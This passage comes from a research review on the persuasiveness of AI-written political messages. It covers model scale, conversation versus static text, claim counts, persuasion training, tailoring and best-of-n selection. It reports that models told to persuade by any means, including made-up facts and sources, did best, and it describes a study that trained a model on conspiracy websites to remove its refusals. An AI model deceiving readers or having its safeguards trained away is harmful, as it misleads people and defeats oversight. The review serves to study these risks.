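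The measure is also very coarse. A dull paragraph and a brilliant one both score 3 if they are legible, on topic and on the right side. So the strongest models may still have room to improve as writers, even though they scored perfectly on these three criteria.

A cleaner test would compare only the usable messages. If the 8-point explanation is right, small models' successful paragraphs should be as persuasive as large models', and the slope of 2.9 points should nearly disappear. If larger models are still more persuasive, something beyond basic competence is contributing. The researchers have published the messages and survey data, so anyone could run a rough version of this test without recruiting new participants.

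Other studies give the task-completion explanation some support. Noels and colleagues report that, in a study by Pauli and colleagues, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request. Jones and Bergen cite a study by Elaraby and colleagues in which people ranked arguments from Llama-2-70B as highly as those from GPT-4. This suggests that persuasiveness levels off among competent models, but Jones and Bergen warn that how persuasive people find an argument is only weakly related to how much it changes their minds.

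### Anthropic's five models

In April 2024, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The paper came out on the day data collection began for the 24-model experiment, and it reported "a clear scaling trend", which at first seems to contradict the idea of a plateau.

The researchers tested two compact models (Claude Instant 1.2 and its successor, Claude 3 Haiku) and three larger, more capable "frontier" models (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on fairly unfamiliar subjects, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions and ethical rules for space exploration. The researchers expected opinions on these subjects to be easier to change. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it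 and rated their support again. Three people judged each argument.

Within each class, every new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive model and roughly matched the human writers, who had competed for a bonus. According to Jones and Bergen, the best model raised support by about half a point on the seven-point scale, or about 8 points out of 100. Their figure for the largest models in the other experiment was 10, which is rather close given how much the two designs differ.

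The main results are compatible. Anthropic compared model generations without giving the models' sizes, and a new generation brings new training data and post-training as well as, possibly, more parameters. Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2 although both were in the compact class, so the improvement may have had little to do with size. Even if size explained all of the improvement, we could tell from five models of unknown size that persuasiveness rises, but not whether the rise is slowing.

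The task-completion explanation, however, fits poorly with the differences in persuasiveness among the five Claude models. All five could presumably write a legible paragraph on the assigned topic, so they should have been about equally persuasive if that were all that mattered. The explanation could still hold if the older models sometimes refused or hedged when they had to argue for one side, since that would count as failing to complete the task. Anthropic did not report a score that would settle this.

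Anthropic gave each model four instructions: to write a compelling case, to use the techniques of an expert rhetorician, to reason logically, and to persuade by any means, including made-up facts and sources. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, and the deceptive instruction worked best overall. The same models wrote about the same claims under each instruction, so unless some instructions made the models fail at the basic task, the content of a competent paragraph must also affect how persuasive it is.

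### Newer models

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are now more than two years old, and the experiments with later models mostly address other questions. In their study of conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, write static messages, but they compared these with conversations with the same model, not with paragraphs from smaller ones. They also estimated the effect of scale, measured by training compute, but for conversation. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also in conversation.

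*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a large experiment on single paragraphs. Each of 7,996 readers read five paragraphs, one of which was an off-topic control, and rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after each. The other four came from a pool of 800 human and AI paragraphs, in which AI had distorted the writing to varying degrees. The experiment can show whether AI paragraphs persuade better than human ones and whether heavier distortion makes a difference, but it doesn't compare models by size, so it can't show whether larger ones are more persuasive.

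The clearest sign of progress since 2024 comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. These models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work had found older models and advertisements indistinguishable. But the newer models differ from the older ones in much more than size, and their ranking depends on the measure. Grok 4 was the weakest model on a graded opinion scale, yet it came out slightly ahead of the older GPT-4.1 on a two-category measure (0.127 versus 0.117). That gap is smaller than the standard error of Grok 4's result alone (0.011).

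None of these newer studies repeats the 24-model design, which used one fixed task, one type of post-training and models of many known sizes. A repeat could exist elsewhere, perhaps in the system cards (safety reports) that developers publish with new models. If there isn't one, the evidence for the shape of the curve above 72 billion parameters comes from two models from early 2024.

A new experiment could settle much of the argument. For the step from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, the logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points and the log-logistic curve a gain of less than 1, so researchers would need to detect a difference of about 2 points. If messages varied as much as they did in the original experiment, 100 messages and about 6,500 readers per model would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With only 30 messages per model, as in the original experiment, no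 number of readers would be enough, because the result would depend too much on which messages each model happened to write. Strong models probably produce fewer botched messages, which would reduce the number of readers needed. The harder part may be finding two models of those sizes whose developers disclose the parameter counts and allow researchers to give both the same post-training.

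## Does saying more, or being able to reply, raise the limit?

A text's short length may itself limit how persuasive it can be. A longer text has room for more arguments, and in a conversation the persuader can also answer the reader's own objections. In the largest experiments, people changed their minds more after talking to a model than after reading a 200-word message from it. The cause of this gain is less clear, because a conversation lets the reader reply but also contains more words and facts and takes up more of the reader's time.

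### Longer static messages

In the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message's length did not significantly predict how persuasive it was. We can learn little about length in general from this result, because the messages only ran from about 150 to 250 words. If the extra 100 words contained four more factual claims, and each claim added 0.3 points (an estimate from conversations, discussed below), the longest messages would be about 1.2 points more persuasive than the shortest. Messages on the same issue from the same model differed by much more than that for other reasons, so the researchers could easily have missed such a gain. They also didn't assign lengths at random, and a model that writes longer messages probably differs in other ways too.

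In a 1984 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, some strong and some weak, for a new exam requirement. Nine arguments persuaded students more than three, even if the arguments were weak, when the exam would not affect them, but quality mattered more than number when it would. *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson, reports a series of experiments mostly about marketing claims. When people knew that the source wanted to persuade them, their impressions improved up to the third positive claim, but a fourth made them sceptical of the whole list.

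These results show that additional arguments can help, do nothing or backfire, depending on how much the reader cares and how much they trust the source. The results don't give a best length for a political paragraph, because an advertisement's fourth unsupported boast may put readers off in a way that a fourth piece of evidence about border policy would not.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a more recent experiment, varied the length of AI-written text at random, but with AI readers. The researchers raised the limit on how much a model could write when it tried to change another model's answer. Longer arguments were more persuasive, especially on questions with an objectively correct answer, although the researchers warn that too much text can dilute the effect. The result may not carry over to people, who, unlike language models, can get bored or skip to the end.

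### From a message to a conversation

The main evidence on conversation comes from three studies that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with three statements on the issue from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged these ratings. Participants could leave after two turns, where a turn is one message from each side, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

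Two of the studies also included a group that read a 200-word static message. Conversation beat the message by 2.94 points when GPT-4o wrote both, and by 3.60 points when GPT-4.5 did. The researchers describe these as gains of 41% and 52%, from which we can work out the effects of the messages themselves:

2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points for GPT-4o

3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points for GPT-4.5

Similar participants answering the same questions moved by about 7 points after reading a message and by more than 10 after a conversation. This is good evidence that neither the readers nor the measurement scale limited the static message's effect to about 7 points.

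The two static effects are also nearly identical, even though GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4o. This is consistent with static messages no longer becoming more persuasive with scale. The evidence is weak, though, because the messages came from separate studies and a one-point difference could have gone undetected.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to reply. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas the average conversation took nine minutes. Participants in a conversation also had to write something, which makes skimming harder.

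### What a claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues think that information explains much of why conversations persuade. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the different instructions they gave the models, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

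The researchers could not change only the number of claims in a conversation, so they randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, and compared the average number of claims and the average final opinion under each strategy. Random assignment makes the groups of participants comparable, but the strategies also differ in tone and structure, and some of the 0.30 points may come from those differences.

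The slope also leaves much of the effect of conversation unexplained. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people by 9.4 points:

5.6 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 points

If the straight line held down to zero claims, a conversation with no factual claims would still move people by 7.7 points. Nobody has shown that it holds that far, and the first few claims may each add much more than 0.30 points.

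The gap between messages and conversations is similarly hard to explain by the number of claims. At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about ten more claims than a message to account for the 3-point gap. But the average conversation contains only 5.6 claims, and a 200-word message has room for several, possibly more than 5.6. Information could still explain the gap, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably made more claims than the weaker models that pull this average down. Counting the claims in the static messages would show whether it does.

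### Two slopes on different scales

In the same 2025 study, conversations became 1.59 points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in training compute. The 24-model experiment found a slope of 2.9 points for static messages. The two experiments measured scale differently, so these figures don't show that scale matters less in conversation.

The 24-model experiment counted parameters. The 2025 study estimated compute, which for the open models is:

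compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Qwen1.5-72B and Llama3-70B are almost the same size, but Llama's developers trained it on five times as many tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The two models are therefore close together on the parameter scale, but Llama is almost five times larger on the compute scale.

Converting one slope into the other requires an assumption about how the amount of training text changes as models grow. If it stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the conversation slope is about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If it grows in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and the slope is about 3.2. The static slope is 2.9, so the return to model size could be either smaller in conversation than in static text or slightly larger.

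The two studies also tested different ranges of model sizes. The smallest model in the 24-model experiment had 70 million parameters. Many messages were unusable at that size, and the improvement from there makes the average slope steeper. The smallest model in the conversation study had 500 million parameters. That study's participants were also British rather than American and discussed different issues.

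Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the gains in conversation were levelling off. A flexible curve did not predict the effects of individual models significantly better than a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so there were diminishing returns to compute but no sign of a maximum. However, most of the upward trend comes from models that the researchers post-trained in the same way. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

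### When interaction added little

Argyle and colleagues reached a different conclusion about conversation in two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 challenged each participant's opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, and the researchers told it not to introduce new arguments. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

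The generic message, the fitted message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The researchers had expected the two conversations to work best.

Sample size explains only part of the disagreement with the 2025 study. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they should have detected a gain of 3. But the gain from conversation may depend on how much people's views shift overall. If the effect is 2.5 to 4 points, a gain of 41% to 52% adds only about 1 to 2 points, which they could have missed in many cases. Still, if conversation had that advantage, their estimates should have tended to favour it, yet in some comparisons the single message had the larger estimated effect.

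The conversations also differed in length and topic. Those in the 2024 experiments were fixed at six turns, and the researchers say their treatments lasted from seconds to a few minutes. The later conversations averaged nine minutes. The 2024 topics were chosen to be divisive, whereas the 707 issues in the later study varied much more.

The difference in content may matter most. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, and the summaries looked similar across formats. If conversation persuades mainly by supplying more information, it should have about the same effect as a paragraph that makes the same case. The evidence for this is thin, because a text with three supporting facts and one with thirty can have the same one-sentence summary.

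Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled the content more tightly. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with one supporting fact, and presented them in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants could not finish until they had seen all five facts. They rated the chatbot higher than the essay or the game, and afterwards considered the topic more important. This suggests that being able to reply can have an effect even when the facts stay the same. But the study relied mainly on people's own reports of their experience and of how they had changed, which can be inaccurate. Game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers did, yet they scored higher on a quiz the next day.

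Other researchers did the opposite, keeping the replies and removing the facts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes a follow-up to the work on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues. When researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, the effect disappeared. Facts may matter more in this case because belief in a conspiracy theory depends on factual claims more than most policy opinions do. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that attention and a polite reply are enough to persuade people by themselves.

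### AI against expert humans

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had strong reasons to persuade well. Participants held text conversations about ten UK policy positions without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers instructed all the AI models to rely on information. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world debating champions. The "selected" members of the public were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

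| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 16 hours of paid research, plus coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

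For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers added a constrained AI, which wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Models don't keep to a word limit very reliably, so the researchers adjusted the instructions every day until the average message length matched the debaters'.

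The constraint lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), leaving it level with the coached debaters. The next table compares the two versions of the AI with the coached debaters. Words per conversation are calculated by multiplying message length by turns, the debaters' claim count from the reported increase after coaching, and the AI effects from the reported gaps.

| | AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
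|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before each message | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation | 1,900 | 350 | 280 |
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Effect (points) | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

Both versions of the AI could reply the same number of times, so this part of its advantage can't have come from longer conversations. The researchers attribute it mainly to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average claim count (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. When claims and words were considered together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. The claims didn't need to be true, since counting only the accurate ones predicted the effects less well. The constraint also lowered participants' ratings of how much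 they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, and of how much they had enjoyed the conversation by about 6 points.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The last two columns of the table show that the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The researchers also compared humans and AI at the same claim count. Humans were 0.9 points behind when the constrained AI was excluded and 1.4 points ahead when it was included. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the change suggests that the constraint hurt the AI by more than the lost claims would predict.

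The delay is an obvious suspect. At 92 seconds a message, participants in the constrained group spent nearly ten minutes waiting. They may have lost interest, or used the time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to argue back in their heads. The experiment can't test this, because it changed length and speed together:

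| | Under 1 second | About 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | 13.8 points | Not tested |
| About 55 words | Not tested | 9.7 points |

Testing either missing combination of length and delay would help separate their effects. If short messages sent instantly also had an effect of about 9.7 points, length would explain the drop. If their effect stayed near 13.8 points, the delay would explain it, and the extra words in the longer messages would have added very little.

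### Why more claims might persuade

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each way has different consequences for a short text.

The simplest possibility is that each claim makes a text a little more persuasive. A 200-word message would then be less persuasive than a long conversation because it has room for fewer claims, and lengthening the message would help. The logarithmic fit suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones, but it doesn't imply a maximum.

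Alternatively, a reader may be waiting, so to speak, for the one argument that matters to her. A nurse might ignore six points about the cost of a health policy and then change her mind because of a seventh about staffing. If each claim independently has a probability p of being the right one, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 5%, an invented figure, seven claims would succeed 30% of the time, 12 claims 46%, 37 claims 85% and 74 claims 98%. This does produce a ceiling, because the chance that a reader meets the right argument can't exceed 100%. It also means that a paragraph could do as well as a long conversation if its writer knew which argument to choose, and that a chance to reply would help mainly by revealing which argument that was.

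The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students seem to have done. A short text could exploit this by listing many brief claims. This would stop working once the list was long enough to make readers suspicious, as in Shu and Carlson's experiments.

More information may also raise the limit for opinions without raising it for actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In their second study, the conversations from which people said they had learned most also changed attitudes most (a correlation of 0.85), but learning had no such relationship with behaviour (−0.16). Instructing a model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and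 the worst for getting people to sign a petition. The kind of information seems to matter. In the contest with human experts, the AI raised about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, after the researchers told it to explain what donations achieve.

### Separating words, claims, time and replies

Existing experiments rarely vary length or the chance to reply on its own, and statistical adjustment can't do much to make up for that. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, for example, Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question and the human persuaders wrote 14. The researchers estimated that this difference accounted for 6.5 percentage points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead in how often people chose the answer it argued for, but the interval ran from almost exactly zero to 12. When they included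 other features of the text, such as how confident it sounded, the estimate fell to 4.8 and was even less certain, so length might explain the whole lead or none of it.

Some researchers have controlled the time people spend. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) required every participant to spend at least three minutes with either a 642-word message or a chatbot, which is a fairer comparison than one minute against nine. However, the two groups differed in other ways. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, while the message made the case for screening. The chatbot group also knew they were talking to an AI, but nobody told the message group that an AI had written what they read. Any of these differences could explain a gap in results between the groups.

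A better experiment could start with ordinary conversations between people and an AI, using the long, information-heavy messages that worked best in 2026. The researchers would save the AI's side of each conversation and use it for other participants:

1. One group would talk to the AI as usual.
2. Another would receive the messages that the AI had written to somebody else, one at a time and at the same pace, after light editing to remove references to that person. They would get the same words and claims, but no answers to their own objections.
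3. A further group would receive the same material all at once, as a static message of about 1,900 words.
4. Others would read shorter or less factual versions: 1,900 words with only 12 claims, and 350 words with the same 12.

The difference between the first two groups would show how much it helps to answer a particular reader. If it were close to zero, the advantage of conversation would come from the material, and a long static message might match it. The versions with 12 claims would separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of length. Two more groups, one sent short messages immediately and the other sent long messages after a delay, could fill the empty cells in the table above.

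The experiment would be large but feasible. The intervals in the 2026 results suggest that people's final ratings vary by about 20 points after adjustment for their starting views. With that much variation, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Seven groups would require about 11,000 people, fewer than in any one of the three 2025 studies. The long static message would be the hardest part, because many people won't read 1,900 words on a policy they don't feel strongly about. The researchers would have to record how far each person read and include in the analysis those who stopped early. Otherwise, they would be comparing everyone who talked to the AI with only the most patient readers.

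## Can better writing, training or tailoring make one paragraph more persuasive?

Even with only 200 words and no chance to reply, a model can follow a better strategy, learn from text that has persuaded people before, or use personal data to fit the message to its reader. It can also write a hundred versions so that someone can test them and keep the best. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, but many of those experiments involved conversations, and the gains may be smaller for a single paragraph.

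### Choosing what to say

In their 2025 study of conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to present facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people already agreed, or borrow the rhetoric of parliamentary debates. Two more, moral reframing and deep canvassing, came from research on changing minds. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's own values, for instance by defending a welfare programme to a patriot as a duty to fellow citizens. Deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's views before making any argument.

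The instruction to provide information worked best. It added 2.29 points to the effect of the basic instruction (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next best added 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. In the later contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that experts who relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on information.

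Much of the advantage probably came from the number of factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, and the instruction increased its persuasiveness more than the older version's. A 200-word paragraph has room for only about ten claims. If the instruction raised the number from five to ten, and each added claim contributed the 0.30 points estimated for conversations, the paragraph would gain 1.5 points. If the instruction instead raised the effect by 27%, as it did in conversation, a paragraph that moves people by 7 points would gain 1.9. Both results are guesses, since nobody has shown that the 0.30 points or the 27% applies to static text.

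Direct evidence on static messages is limited but consistent. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, logic and evidence were more persuasive than rhetoric and emotion. Hackenburg and colleagues' 24-model experiment provides little evidence about strategy because it used three slightly different wordings of the same request. Still, moral and emotional language didn't predict a message's effect there either. Facts may therefore add a point or two, but researchers haven't found a writing style that reliably adds more.

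### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training for persuasion in their study of conversation. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the research. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each candidate reply would move the person. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

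The reward model discards the persuading model's weaker drafts but doesn't change how the persuading model writes. The table compares the gains with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025.

| Change | Models | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Open (Llama) | 0.26, not significant |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | Open (Llama) | 2.32 |
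| Choosing replies with a reward model | Commercial | 0.63 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI | GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The commercial models gained much less, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this was because each model's candidate replies were too alike. If 12 drafts would all move a person by between 8.5 and 9 points, choosing the best one would add at most half a point.

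The last row of the table counts against another explanation for the small gain, that commercial models are approaching a ceiling in conversation. The researchers believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, so the newer one improved by 3.50 points through post-training alone. That is slightly more than the 3.19 points they expect from a hundredfold increase in training compute. OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed, so we don't know whether the same training would make a single paragraph more persuasive.

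The reward model's gain might be smaller in static text, because it would be used to select a text only once instead of a reply at each of seven turns. But the candidates would be whole arguments, which may differ more than single replies do.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, directly tested how a model's training affects the persuasiveness of its static texts. They asked 835 Americans to rate their views on ten questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, before and after reading a text on each. Some read neutral texts, while others read persuasive texts tailored to their personal details and written by GPT-4 or by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one of three stages of training.

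The researchers first trained the Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused some requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's experiment. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trained the model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had shifted a reader's opinion more. The figures below use the study's own rating scale, so they can only be compared with each other.

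| Text | Average change | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 | – |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama after training on arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Training on arguments more than doubled the effect, which suggests that training can make static text more persuasive. But the model had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may have come from teaching it to write an ordinary argument again. That would be another form of the task-completion effect from the 24-model experiment.

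The result for GPT-4 is also suspicious, because GPT-4 has moved readers by several points in much larger experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues report a further analysis in which GPT-4 beats the neutral text among readers with low, middling and high starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with two nearly identical averages. They didn't preregister the study, so we can't check their analysis against a plan published in advance.

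Preference optimisation added almost nothing to persuasiveness, perhaps because of its training data. Anthropic had only three people judge each argument, so many of the "better" arguments in the training pairs probably succeeded because one of their readers was easily persuaded.

An earlier project avoided this problem by using far more data. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Singh and colleagues collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets. Both tweets in a pair had the same author, but one had received many more likes. They trained a small model on explanations of these differences, and it beat GPT-4 at making text more persuasive. But likes measure popularity, and people mostly like what they already agree with.

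### Fitting the message to the reader

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether political messages tailored to each reader persuade better than one message for everybody. The messages were static and about 200 words long. For some participants, a web application added details such as age, race and party to GPT-4's instructions during the survey. Other participants read a generic message or, as a check, one that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong details.

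| Issue | Generic (points) | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to the wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be chance. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval for the effect of tailoring that runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9, so a benefit of more than a point looks unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more details about each person didn't help either.

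Messages fitted to the wrong details had half the effect of generic ones, so GPT-4 was evidently changing something that mattered to readers. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for donation appeals. Wrongly fitted appeals consistently raised less money than generic ones, but correctly fitted appeals raised more in only one of two studies, so bad tailoring seems to put readers off more easily than good tailoring persuades them.

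Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or reduce them all to one typical view. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored and generic messages moved people about equally, and their text analysis showed that the two made much the same core arguments in recognisably different language. That similarity may also limit tailoring, because a reader who has already rejected an argument may still reject it when it is addressed to her as a mother or a Republican.

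Other researchers have found larger benefits. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages influenced people more than generic ones. They also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. That would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal data from any advantage GPT-4 has over a human, and the experiment used interactive exchanges rather than single texts.

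Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that their result doesn't show that tailoring can't work. But they pointed out that campaigns actually have demographic data, and that some of the studies supporting tailoring had small samples or didn't measure attitude change directly. Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go. Hackenburg and Margetts address what campaigns can do now, while Teeny and Matz address what somebody with better data might do.

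The 2025 study of conversation used better data. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it. In others, they trained models on this information and nine personal details. Across all versions, personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point.

This may understate the value of knowing a reader's reasons before writing a paragraph. In a conversation, a model without personal data can soon make up the difference by asking what the person thinks, which isn't possible in a single paragraph. A test of static messages written with and without each reader's own explanation would show whether this information helps more in a paragraph than in a conversation.

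### Writing a hundred and keeping the best

Because models write so cheaply, a campaign can generate many paragraphs and choose the best. If the true effects of a set of paragraphs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best one will beat the average by roughly k × s, where k depends only on the number of paragraphs. The last column sets s to 3.42 points, Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of the spread between messages in the 24-model experiment.

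| Paragraphs | k | Lead of the best one if s = 3.42 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 13.2 |

An average paragraph in that experiment moved people by 5.77 points. If the effects of paragraphs follow a bell curve, the best of 100 would move people by more than 14 points. Each tenfold increase in the number of paragraphs written would improve the best one by less than the last increase did, but a bell curve has no maximum. Nobody knows whether the effects of real paragraphs still follow a bell curve that far from the average.

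The figure of 8.6 points is almost certainly too high for one good model. One reason is that the 3.42-point figure is partly based on messages from weak models that often failed at the basic task. Suppose again that every usable message moves readers by 8 points and every failed one has no effect. If half the messages fail, the effects across all messages have a standard deviation of 4 points, even though the usable ones are equally good. Picking the best of a hundred messages would then work no better than using any single message from a stronger model that never fails.

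It is hard to say how much these failures widened the estimate. Each message from the smallest models had about 12 readers, compared with about 80 for the largest, and the analysis gave more weight to the better-measured messages. But the 3.42 points also include differences between models that extra drafts from one model wouldn't provide. If one model argues well about foreign aid and another about border policy, the difference adds to the spread between messages, but a campaign that uses only one of them can't benefit from it. For 100 drafts by one strong model on one issue, a standard deviation of 2 points seems a more reasonable guess, which gives a lead of 5.0 points.

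Even that assumes the campaign knows which paragraph is best. In practice, it has to test them on a limited number of readers, and the apparent winner is often a decent paragraph that got lucky. Reliability is the share of the variation in test results that reflects real differences between paragraphs, and the expected gain shrinks with its square root:

true lead of the apparent winner ≈ k × s × √reliability

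Suppose that 80 people read each of the 100 drafts, for a total of 8,000, and that their answers have the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier. Chance then contributes a standard deviation of 30 ÷ √80 ≈ 3.4 points to the results, compared with 2 points of real differences:

reliability = 2² ÷ (2² + 3.35²) ≈ 0.26

The winner would seem to beat the average by nearly 10 points, but its true lead would be about 2.6 points. The next table shows how the lead depends on both assumptions.

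| Reliability of the test | Lead if s = 3.42 (points) | Lead if s = 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With a spread of 2 points, reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take 225 readers per draft, or 22,500 in total. Choosing one paragraph on one issue would therefore take nearly as many people as the whole 24-model experiment.

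A reward model could choose without any readers, but it would have to predict persuasion well. The conversation results allow a rough estimate of the gain. If picking the best of 12 to 20 replies adds 0.63 points for commercial models, picking the best of 100 would add about 0.9 under the same bell-curve assumption. For open models, it would add about 3.6.

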